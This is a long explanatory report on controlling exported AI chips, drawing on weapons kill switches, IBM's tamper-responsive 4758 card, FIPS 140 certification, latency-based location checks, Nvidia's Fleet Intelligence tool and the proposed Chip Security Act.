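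Fear of dependence did affect a different Swiss purchase. The United States diverted Switzerland's Patriot air defence systems to Ukraine, delaying Switzerland's deliveries by four to five years. The Swiss government then looked for a second, European system, which it said would reduce its dependence on "a single country" (AFP's *Swiss eyeing fewer F-35 fighters, reshaping defence set-up* (2026)).

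**Denmark** had the most specific reason for concern, because President Trump was demanding Greenland, which is Danish territory. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee and had helped choose the F-35, said he regretted the choice and could imagine the United States threatening to deactivate Denmark's weapons to get Greenland. The government still announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more F-35s, on top of the 27 it had already ordered.

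The fear seems to have mattered most to countries that had least to lose by acting on it. Spain and Portugal had no F-35s on order, and Canada could still stop at 16. Denmark already had a fleet, along with pilots, hangars and spare parts. Britain also had a fleet, and Justin Bronk of the RUSI think tank in London estimated that it would need a decade to build a credible force without the F-35. He argued that a country's reliance on American satellites, communications and munitions is a bigger problem than its F-35 data. If AI chips follow the same pattern, new customers would be quicker to reject a lockable chip than customers whose data centres and software already depend on Nvidia.

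### Iran's F-14s

Nobody has yet cut off an operating F-35 fleet, so the best evidence of how long a dependent aircraft lasts without the seller's support comes from Iran's F-14s. In the 1970s Iran, then an American ally, ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, the US Navy's most advanced fighter. It had received 79 when the 1979 revolution made the two countries enemies. The United States ended its support and embargoed parts, and in 1980 Iraq invaded Iran.

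Iran kept some of the aircraft flying throughout the eight-year war that followed. In 1984 the Pentagon reportedly estimated that Iran could fly only 15 to 20 of them. In February 1985, by most accounts, 25 flew over Tehran in one formation. Five or six years without support had therefore grounded perhaps two-thirds to four-fifths of the fleet, and American officials seem to have somewhat overestimated the effect.

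The decline then slowed. Published inventories from the 2010s and early 2020s still listed about 40 F-14s, although outsiders could not tell how many could fly or had a working radar. In June 2025, 46 years after the cut-off and almost two decades after the US Navy retired the F-14, Israel released footage of a strike on F-14s at a Tehran airfield.

Iran managed this by taking parts from grounded aircraft, buying others on the black market and learning to make or repair some itself. To curb the smuggling, the United States had many of its own F-14s shredded after the Navy retired them in 2006, and Congress banned the sale of surplus parts in 2008. But in 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration had secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for Hawk air defence missiles, although not for the F-14s. An embargo on parts has to hold for decades, under governments with different priorities.

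An F-35 fleet would probably fare worse, because its operator could take wheels and pumps from grounded jets but could not get new data about enemy radars from them. An AI chip would fare much better than either aircraft, because it has almost no parts that wear out and needs no information about an enemy. Withholding service would therefore have little effect on smuggled chips, though it could matter a great deal for the machines that make chips.

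### Limits set before delivery

The United States took a different approach with HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that it began giving Ukraine in June 2022. The launcher can fire guided rockets about 80 kilometres and a larger missile, ATACMS, up to about 300. In December 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing American officials, that the Pentagon had secretly modified the launchers before delivery so that they could not fire long-range missiles. The Biden administration feared that Ukraine would fire such missiles into Russia and widen the war.

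The United States was not giving Ukraine ATACMS at the time, so the modification was a backup that would have mattered only if Ukraine had obtained the missiles from another country.

A limit built in this way needs no connection. Nobody has to notice misuse or send an order, and an enemy cannot forge a message to trigger it. But the seller has to decide in advance which uses to forbid, and may change its mind. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023 with American approval, so by then the United States had removed the limit from at least some launchers or supplied others without it. Washington similarly changed its mind about Nvidia's H20 chip, restricting it in April 2025 and relenting in July.

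Ukraine's HIMARS also depended on American information. In February 2023 Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that they needed the United States to supply or confirm coordinates for the great majority of their strikes. The United States could therefore restrict the launchers without touching them. It withheld this kind of information when it stopped sharing intelligence for about a week in March 2025.

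### Zittrain's proposal

In June 2014 the jihadist group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with American equipment for three Iraqi army divisions, including Humvees, helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS used some of this equipment to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. The United States then bombed the captured equipment and sent more weapons to the Kurds.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, responded with an essay in Scientific American, *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. He noted that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple let owners disable stolen phones, and asked why tanks and missiles should not have something similar. He described what amounts to a permission lock, in which a tank or missile with onboard electronics would work past a set expiry date only if it received a coded renewal from a satellite. Renewal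 would be automatic unless someone had reported the weapon stolen.

He considered three parties that could hold the switch. The simplest choice was the army that received the weapons, so that Iraq could have disabled its own lost tanks. Giving the switch to the supplying government would be more radical and would turn weapons "into a service rather than a product". The third choice was the UN Security Council, although he expected China or Russia to veto most attempts to use it.

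How much an expiring licence would have helped at Mosul depends on its length. Slashdot's version of the proposal suggests renewal "every six months or so". With six-month licences and evenly spread expiry dates, about two-thirds of the captured weapons would still have worked when ISIS took the dam in August, two months after Mosul fell. One-month licences would all have expired by then, but Iraqi units would have had to receive a renewal every month during the war.

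Zittrain raised several objections himself. The switch might fail, or an enemy might trigger it. Tanks start without a key because crews lose keys in battle. Sellers who trusted the switch might also export more weapons, which would backfire if the switch proved easy to defeat. In an interview for Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, he accepted that no safeguard is certain once an enemy has the weapon, and thought the useful measure was the time and effort needed to break the lock.

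*Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a post on Bruce Schneier's widely read security blog, linked to the essay and drew dozens of replies, most of them hostile. The commenters used pseudonyms or gave no credentials, so their replies are useful only for the arguments they make.

Several readers expected an enemy to find a way to send the stop signal, through a software flaw, a bribe or a break-in at the manufacturer. Zittrain's expiry date partly answers this. He told Popular Science that a hacker could at most keep a stolen weapon working past its date, because there is no stop signal to forge. But an enemy could still disable an army's weapons by blocking the renewals for long enough. One reader added that missiles sit in bunkers for up to twenty years with the power off, so nothing inside them would keep track of the date.

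Others argued that soldiers need weapons that always fire, and that they would remove a switch themselves after its first error. One cited GPS as a precedent. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal so that enemies could not navigate as precisely as its own forces. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the army had too few military receivers and its troops used civilian ones, so the government turned the degradation off for the duration of the war. Like the Air Force with its Minuteman codes, the government set aside a control that got in the way of fighting.

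The last objection was that nobody would buy such weapons. One reader thought a switch could work only in a weapon that could not run without a lot of software, such as the F-35, and asked which country would want a weapon that the United States could disarm at will. Zittrain had conceded that many buyers would go elsewhere, while others might find that only the United States was willing to sell to them. Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly support Zittrain's view. Fear of American control made some governments hesitate, but Denmark ordered more F-35s after a senior Danish legislator publicly warned that Washington might deactivate the country's weapons.

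## Tamper-responsive hardware and what its certification shows

Zittrain's expiring tank would have had to check its own licence while ISIS held it, and someone with tools and time could have opened it and attacked the part that did the checking. A smuggled AI chip would be in the same position, so any lock in an adversary's possession needs physical protection as well as a good code. The strongest publicly known kind is tamper-responsive hardware, which detects interference and reacts, usually by erasing its secret keys (zeroization). Companies have sold it since at least the 1990s, largely to guard banks' keys, and governments run a testing scheme for it, so outsiders know much more about it than about nuclear locks.

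### Why visible damage is not enough

Smith and Weingart (1998) describe in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* how IBM designed a tamper-responsive device. They did not believe that tough packaging or packaging that shows damage could stop a determined attacker at a price customers would pay.

Damage to a device reveals tampering only if someone competent looks for it. Smith and Weingart feared that an attacker could reassemble a device well enough to fool trained analysts. The person who unpacks a device rarely knows how to check it, and may be the attacker. The manufacturer knows how, but may not want to be liable for approving a device that someone had altered.

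Ansari proposes that interference with an AI chip should leave evidence an inspector can find. This standard faces the same difficulties, although a government inspector would have a reason to look hard, which IBM could not expect its customers to have.

### Inside the IBM 4758

IBM's device was the 4758, a server card containing its own small computer, which went on sale in August 1997. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) traces it to a 1980s IBM project to prevent software piracy. The designers therefore had to assume that the machine's owner might be the attacker, as the designers of a lock on AI chips would.

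IBM wrapped the electronics in several layers of flexible sheet that carry a grid of fine conductors. Circuits inside monitor the grid for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. IBM then embedded the package in a filling material very similar to the conductors, so that an attacker could hardly cut through the filling without disturbing the conductors. A thin cable exits through the folds of the sheet because an ordinary socket would have needed an opening.

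An attacker might try to make the electronics malfunction or to prevent the erasure without disturbing the wrapping. The card therefore has sensors for temperature, supply voltage and radiation, and generates its own clock signals instead of relying on the server's.

A small battery powers the sensors when the server is off, so an attacker cannot disable them by unplugging the card. The same battery powers the memory that holds the secrets. This memory loses its contents without power, so disconnecting the battery erases the secrets.

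When the circuits detect tampering, they cut the power to the battery-backed memory and stop the rest of the card. They do this without the card's processor, because software would react too slowly. Larger amounts of data are stored in memory that keeps its contents without power and that no circuit can reliably erase in time. The card encrypts that data with a key from the battery-backed memory, so erasing the key makes the data unreadable.

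One of the secrets is a private key that identifies the card. Each card generates its own key in the factory, and IBM signs a certificate for it. The card can later use the key to prove to a remote party that it is genuine and what software it runs, which is an early form of attestation. A card that has erased its key can no longer do this. Because each card generates its own secrets, extracting one card's key does not reveal any other's, though a design flaw would affect all of them.

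IBM used the 4758 to comply with an export rule. It had hired developers outside the United States to write encryption software, and American restrictions allowed the code to run only on cards under the contractor's control. IBM could sign a loading command that only particular cards would accept. This is a rare example of commercial hardware enforcing an export restriction after delivery, although the contractors holding the cards had little motive to attack them.

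Sealing a device also prevents an honest owner from checking what is in it. Smith and Weingart suggest that a suspicious customer could buy several cards and open some of them. That would work for AI chips too, but they cost around $40,000 each, and few customers could make sense of what they found.

### False alarms

A tamper-responsive device must react before it is clear whether an attack will succeed, so it will sometimes destroy the secrets of an owner who has done nothing wrong. Smith and Weingart call such accidents arguably inevitable in many designs.

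If the 4758's supply voltage falls too low, or the card gets hotter than its operating limit, it pauses until conditions return to normal. It treats more extreme conditions as an attack and permanently erases its secrets. Storage in the cold, heat beyond the storage limit, too high a voltage and significant radiation all trigger this erasure, as does a clumsy battery change or a battery that runs down while the server is off.

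Transport is a particular risk. IBM armed each card in the factory so that nobody could alter it on the way to the customer, so the card had to stay within its safe temperature range throughout shipping and storage. A freezing night in a delivery van could ruin a shipment that nobody had tampered with.

An owner in that position has lost the use of the card and any keys on it that were not copied elsewhere. The maker cannot safely restore the card, because an attacker who has taken one apart can see everything about an erased card. An altered card can therefore look exactly like a card that got cold. IBM's designers devised a revival procedure that gave the card a new certificate marking it as revived, so that others could treat it with caution, but the support team decided not to offer the procedure.

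Frequent false alarms would make that refusal hard to maintain for AI chips. If 0.1% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre erased themselves by mistake each year (a hypothetical rate), the owner would lose ten chips, worth about $400,000, and have its work interrupted. Customers would demand a way to revive them. A smuggler could then send in a tampered chip and claim that cold had triggered the erasure.

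### The four levels of FIPS 140

Few buyers can test a sealed device themselves, so they rely on certificates. The main standard is FIPS 140, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 1994. It applies to cryptographic modules, meaning hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. The second version, FIPS 140-2 of 2001, has four levels of physical protection:

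| Level | Physical protection | What happens when someone opens the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components | Nothing |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks | The seal or coating shows damage |
| 3 | A strong enclosure | The module erases its keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A complete protective envelope, with defences against abnormal voltage and temperature | The module erases its keys if someone penetrates it from any direction |

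Only Level 4 suits a device that an adversary owns. An attacker who holds a Level 3 module can avoid triggering its tamper response by getting in without opening the doors. DataLocker's *FIPS 140-2 levels explained* reproduces the Level 4 wording, which requires a very high probability of detecting any penetration. Physical security is only one of eleven areas that the laboratory rates, and a module's overall level is its lowest rating across them. A module with a Level 4 enclosure may therefore have a lower overall level on its certificate.

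The 4758 was the first device to reach Level 4. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes what that took. The laboratory could try any physical attack. IBM also had to model the card's core software mathematically and prove that the model stayed secure, which it did with a program that checks proofs. The documents came to nearly 1,000 pages. Learning to make the package on a production line was at least as hard as designing it. IBM's later cards, including the 4765, 4767 and 4769, also reached Level 4.

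Taken literally, the Level 4 standard required the card to detect any hole, however small, and no laboratory could test for that. IBM, the laboratory and NIST eventually agreed on a specification that reflected the best penetration tools of the time. Even a Level 4 certificate therefore means only that a device withstood the attacks one laboratory could mount in a particular year. Smith and Weingart wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists and that physical security would remain a race between attackers and defenders.

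The maker of a module hires an accredited independent laboratory, which tests it and sends the results to a joint American and Canadian office for review. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, that office has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 are active. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need encryption, and NIST treats data encrypted with any other module as unencrypted. The laboratories have an incentive to be lenient because the companies they judge pay them, though the government review partly checks this.

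### The move to FIPS 140-3

The third version, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), keeps the four levels and takes its detailed requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The main change is a set of requirements on attacks that don't open the device, such as measuring its power use to work out its secrets. Twenty years earlier, Smith and colleagues had asked for a clear position on power measurement.

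NIST began accepting modules for testing under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and had stopped accepting new ones under FIPS 140-2 by April 2022. The older certificates remained valid for new systems until September 21, 2026, when they moved to a "Historical" list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may keep using the older modules, and buy more of them, for existing systems, but new systems need FIPS 140-3. The change covers IBM's FIPS 140-2 certificates too, but it did not make the cards any easier to break into.

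Many replacement modules were not yet certified. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 614 certified FIPS 140-3 modules, with another 285 under review and 234 in laboratories. Cloud companies waiting for a new module to be certified could keep the old one or adopt the new one early, but had to record either choice as a risk.

In April 2025, the widely used encryption software OpenSSL added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, but the certificate covering them came about 19 months later, in November 2026 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). By December, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records Hurst had collected covered the main new algorithms, and six of those 23 were for hardware.

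A similar delay would be a serious problem for AI chips, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year. A chip that had to wait 19 months for a certificate would go on sale after its successor. If the maker sold it before certifying it, any fault the laboratory found would be in chips that were already abroad. Makers can shorten the process by certifying changes to an approved module rather than starting again, which would help if successive chips shared the same lock.

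### What the certificates did not cover

The 4758's best-known weakness was in its software. In 2001 researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that someone with authorised access could obtain secret keys through IBM's banking software for the card. They used commands that the software accepted as valid, so the enclosure stayed intact and no sensor reacted. Their account, *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, calls the card "pretty secure" physically and says there was no known physical attack on it. IBM later corrected the software.

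The Level 4 certificate was accurate, but it covered only the hardware and the basic software that controls which programs the card will load. The banking software was a separate layer on top. Two years earlier, Smith and colleagues had pointed out that FIPS 140-1 had detailed tests for physical penetration but no equivalent rules for software. They suggested that the highest level might also require a module to survive a free-form attack on its software by experts. A lock on an AI chip would sit among far more software than the 4758 had, including drivers that the maker updates frequently.

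Payment terminals, the devices shoppers type their PINs into, had a more basic problem. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes practical, cheap attacks on two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed the payment industry's own approval process rather than FIPS 140. Their tamper protection guarded some parts of each terminal but left sensitive data exposed elsewhere. According to the researchers, an attack should have cost $25,000, but IT Pro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* reports that theirs needed only everyday materials.

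In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009), the same researchers blamed both the design of the terminals and the process that had certified them. They had reported their findings in November 2007, and in February 2008 they sent questions to both manufacturers, Visa, the British payments association and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Ingenico, one of the manufacturers, did not reply.

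An attack costing $25,000 per chip would raise the price of a smuggled chip by more than half, while one using household materials would add almost nothing. A regulator could not tell from the certificate alone which attack to expect.

Certification can also miss flaws in firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Hurst (2026), in *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, found that many certified modules depend on start-up code outside the boundary the laboratory examined. Several use versions of an open-source program called U-Boot, in some cases to check that the rest of the firmware is genuine. Researchers at the security company Binarly recently found flaws in how U-Boot does that check. The flaws were in the ordinary code around the mathematics, which was itself sound.

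The public record isn't enough to tell whether any given certified product has those flaws, because manufacturers modify U-Boot and often do not document how. Hurst advises Binarly, which sells this kind of analysis, but anyone can check his point about the boundary against the published certificates. He regards a certificate as a starting point for questions to the maker. NIST similarly warns in the standard that meeting the requirements is not enough to make a module secure.

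Certificates also cover little of what happens outside the device. Smith and colleagues noted that a module may obey commands signed with its controllers' private keys, but FIPS 140-1 did not address how the controllers stored those keys. By Blair's account, the code for the Minuteman lock was eight zeros, and a laboratory could have certified the lock without finding that out.

### From a small card to an AI accelerator

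The 4758 was easier to cool than an AI chip. Its main processor was a 486, common in home computers of the early 1990s, which draws a few watts. Dyer and colleagues report that the sealed package still trapped heat and limited how fast the components could run. An Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts, about as much as a small room heater, and newer chips draw more. A metal plate pressed against the chip has to carry that heat away continuously. Wrapping and filling like the 4758's would sit between the chip and the plate and slow the heat transfer.

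Data also has to get out. The 4758 exchanged data with its server through one thin cable, and the separation between its internal and external wiring slowed the traffic. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, over many more connections. An enclosure would have to let all those connections through without giving an attacker a way in.

Maintenance is the third difficulty. Nobody repairs a 4758, because opening it destroys its secrets. But data centre technicians replace cooling parts, reseat boards and swap failed components, often while the machines around them keep running. Much of that work would trigger a tamper sensor just as an attack would. The maker could send its own staff to do it, as DMG Mori does when it installs a machine tool, but many large data centres would need those staff constantly.

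One option is to enclose a whole server or rack, and researchers have proposed protected enclosures for AI chips. Another is to protect only the small part of the chip that stores keys and checks licences. That part uses little power, which solves the heat problem, and it needs no repair. But it must control a much larger unprotected part, so an attacker can attack the connection between them instead. Designers can easily protect the obvious parts and miss the rest, as the payment terminals show.

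Level 4 hardware has also mostly been used in safer places than a smuggler's warehouse. Banks want their cards to keep working and guard the rooms that hold them. No physical attack on the 4758 is publicly known, which is encouraging, but few people have had both the opportunity and a strong reason to open one. A chip that sells for $40,000 and is scarce in China would attract much better-funded attempts.

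### Chips that work without their keys

Erasing a device's keys disables it only if it cannot work without them. The 4758 exists to protect keys, so a thief who triggers the erasure loses what he wanted to steal. But someone who buys a smuggled AI chip wants its computing power, and a chip can do arithmetic without a secret key. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge this limit even for the 4758. If someone replaced the damaged card's stored code, it might still run the same application software, but it could not authenticate itself or read the data it had encrypted.

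The effect of erasing an AI chip's keys would therefore depend on the type of control. If the chip only had to report its location, erasing its keys would end the reports, but the chip could go on training models. To a regulator, it would look like a chip that was broken or switched off. Under a permission lock, a chip without keys could not prove its identity to obtain a new licence, so it would stop when the old one expired, provided the part that checks the licence still worked. If an attacker had already disabled that part, erasing the keys would not stop the chip.

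A chip maker could avoid this problem by making the chip unable to compute without its keys, much as some nuclear locks disable the warhead itself. Every false alarm would then disable a customer's working chip.

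## Checking where an AI chip is

Chip makers and governments are closer to adopting location verification than any other control, partly because a wrong result leads to an inquiry instead of a shutdown. By late 2026 Nvidia was running one version of it, and Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to show that their chips had not been diverted.

The relocation locks on machine tools use GPS, which works poorly inside a data centre. The method proposed for chips instead measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Because no message can travel faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be.

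### From delay to distance

The chip must hold a private key, a secret number that no other chip has. The party doing the checking must run a server in a known place, which engineers call a landmark. The check then has three steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
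3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against a public key that the maker recorded at the factory.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another machine closer to the server.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the server sends the challenge, the two messages together covered at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to this limit. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the chip add delay. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator who could not rule out a radio link would set the limit for a four-millisecond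 reply at 600 kilometres.

A congested network or an operator who holds back the reply can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer, as long as the chip's key stays secret. If someone copied the key out of the chip, a computer in the approved place could answer for it, and the timing would no longer show where the chip is. The method therefore depends on hardware that protects the key, which is what IBM designed the 4758 to do.

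The server also has to be fairly close to the chip. A reply from Malaysia to a server in California might take 200 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 20,000 kilometres. This is half the circumference of the Earth, so the check would not rule out any location. A chip in Malaysia could reply to a server across the strait in Singapore in two milliseconds, which would prove that it was within 200 kilometres. The nearest part of China is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so even a ten-millisecond reply would show that the chip was not there.

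Location is harder to check in Vietnam, one of the countries through which C4ADS traced smuggled shipments. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need to receive a chip's reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. A legitimate data centre with a slow connection might fail that test.

### How accurate the check is

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That distance corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, including the time the chip spends signing, so only a server in the same metropolitan area could get an answer that fast.

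An extra half a millisecond of delay in network equipment would widen the limit from 20 miles to about 50, so estimates of 20 and 50 miles can both be right for the same method on different networks. Either limit would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a chip could still move from an approved customer to an unapproved one in a data centre a few miles away without failing the check.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

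In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers install on their servers to monitor the power use, temperature and health of their chips. It can also show where the chips are. Its limitation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, was that customers could choose whether to use it. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that Nvidia presented the tool as a way to manage large numbers of chips and said it was not a kill switch.

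EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool infers location from communication delays and from data that the servers report about themselves. TechRound, relaying a Reuters report, describes timing checks between customers' machines and Nvidia's own servers. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the software is free and open source. It also uses cryptography to check that a chip is genuine and unaltered. Because the source is open, customers can read the code that sends their data to Nvidia, which should ease some of their suspicion, but they still cannot read the software inside the chip.

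On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the software let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" and covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that products were where they should be.

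The 100,000 is Nvidia's own count, and the company did not give a total. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips to China in 2025 alone.

Making the tool compulsory matters more than the present number. While it was optional, a smuggler could leave it out and look like a lawful owner who hadn't installed it. If every foreign neocloud has to use it, a company whose chips never report will stand out. The rule would cover companies like Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out Nvidia chips and is under US investigation over smuggling. It might not cover a front posing as another kind of business, like the sham property company in the Florida case.

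Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a provider that refuses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, so one possible penalty is losing partner status. That would probably hurt a real cloud company but would mean little to a shell company that expects to disappear.

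Older chips are a bigger gap. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest product lines, according to the same Voltgrid article. TechRound reports that Nvidia is considering options for the earlier Hopper and Ampere lines, which include the H100, H200 and A100. The gap therefore includes the chips in the Florida case and the roughly one million H200s that the Institute for Progress thought the January 2026 rule might let into China.

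Nvidia was under pressure when it made the announcement. Jensen Huang was due to face a Senate committee about smuggling three days later, and the Commerce Department had just begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for buyers who had already passed screening, but that his company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped to get licences approved. Honest buyers may readily accept tracking if it brings them chips sooner.

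### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Act in May 2025, and the text has changed several times since. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026, would make Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", which includes any country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

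Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic confirmation, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- timing checks through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted

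The second of these, which the bill calls an attestation, is a company's statement about its chips, not a signed message produced by the chips. An American company can make this statement only if it keeps continuous control over how the chips are run, repaired and thrown away. An American cloud company operating its own data centre in Malaysia could meet that condition, but a distributor that resells chips could not.

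Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and buyers, so it could accept a yearly statement from a large American company and insist on timing checks for a new firm in a smuggling hub. This would place the strictest requirements where the risk is highest. But the strength of the law would depend on later decisions at Commerce, which could satisfy it with audits alone. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants used replica servers to get past audits.

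Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds a related weakness. The audits must be "periodic" but need not be a surprise, so an operator who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal training, but the point does not depend on legal expertise, since nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. The dates below apply if the president signs it at the end of December 2026.

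| Time after signing | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Late July 2027 | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Commerce publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | End of 2027 | Final rules appear, and exported chips need a mechanism |
| 2 years | End of 2028 | Commerce reports on stronger mechanisms, and again in each of the next three years |
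| Up to 4 years | End of 2030 | Commerce may require stronger mechanisms identified in the first of those reports |

At Nvidia's yearly pace, three or four generations of chips could go on sale before the stronger rules applied.

Earlier versions were stricter. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce 180 days and called specifically for location verification. An August 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year. By March 2026, audits and company statements also counted. The June 2026 text added that Commerce need not go beyond its own recommendations to Congress. Rehman suspects the chip industry obtained the longer deadlines but offers no evidence.

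The rule on tampering also became weaker. Under the March 2026 text that Rehman quotes, the final rules had to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in permitted hands or there was evidence of tampering or spoofing. Under the June text, the rules "may include" that duty. Both versions allow a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before reporting. Ansari wants chips to preserve evidence of interference, but that evidence is of little use if the first person to see it doesn't have to report it.

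One of the more useful provisions would have Commerce estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale. For machine tools, the only public figure is the price a Russian firm quoted to an undercover journalist.

### The clause on kill switches

The June text does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Supporters rely heavily on this clause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds to Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", by saying that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

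The clause only means that Commerce cannot treat the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch. It does not stop a manufacturer from building one, and another clause leaves the department's existing powers over exports unchanged. Neither clause gives foreign buyers a legal guarantee that American chips will never contain a kill switch.

The Act also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This makes it cheaper and quicker to apply, since software can add checks to chips that are already designed. But timing checks are only as good as the protection of the chip's key, and the Act would leave that protection as the manufacturers built it.

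Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflicted with national security, and that its other powers could not deal with the spread of uncontrolled foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before doing so. Its first report could recommend easing export limits on chips that have a mechanism. Confidence in the control might then lead to more chips being sent abroad, as with the code locks on nuclear weapons.

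The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the Act to cost little to administer. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes ten more staff at an average of $240,000 a year each, and a total of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO does not list visits to data centres among their tasks, so exporters would presumably do most of the checking. The estimate also excludes what the mechanisms would cost chip makers, because conditions on an export licence are not a "mandate" under the law that governs CBO's estimates.

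### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Huizenga offered his amendment in June. The House passed its version of the defence bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's version and the final compromise were still to be settled.

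In mid-November, senators were considering the Act and two other chip security bills for their version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators were expected to release a final text in December.

On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported for the first time a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, which members of his committee wanted in the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays the news from Politico, does not name the bills. His support probably helps the Act, because his committee handles export controls in the Senate, but it was still undecided that day whether the final defence bill would include the Act.

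Huang testified before Scott's committee the same morning. He told Scott he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Now that Huang has conceded that smuggling happens, the argument over the Act is mainly about whether its methods would work.

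### Can it be done?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsored the bill, had said in 2025 that the technical tools existed, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

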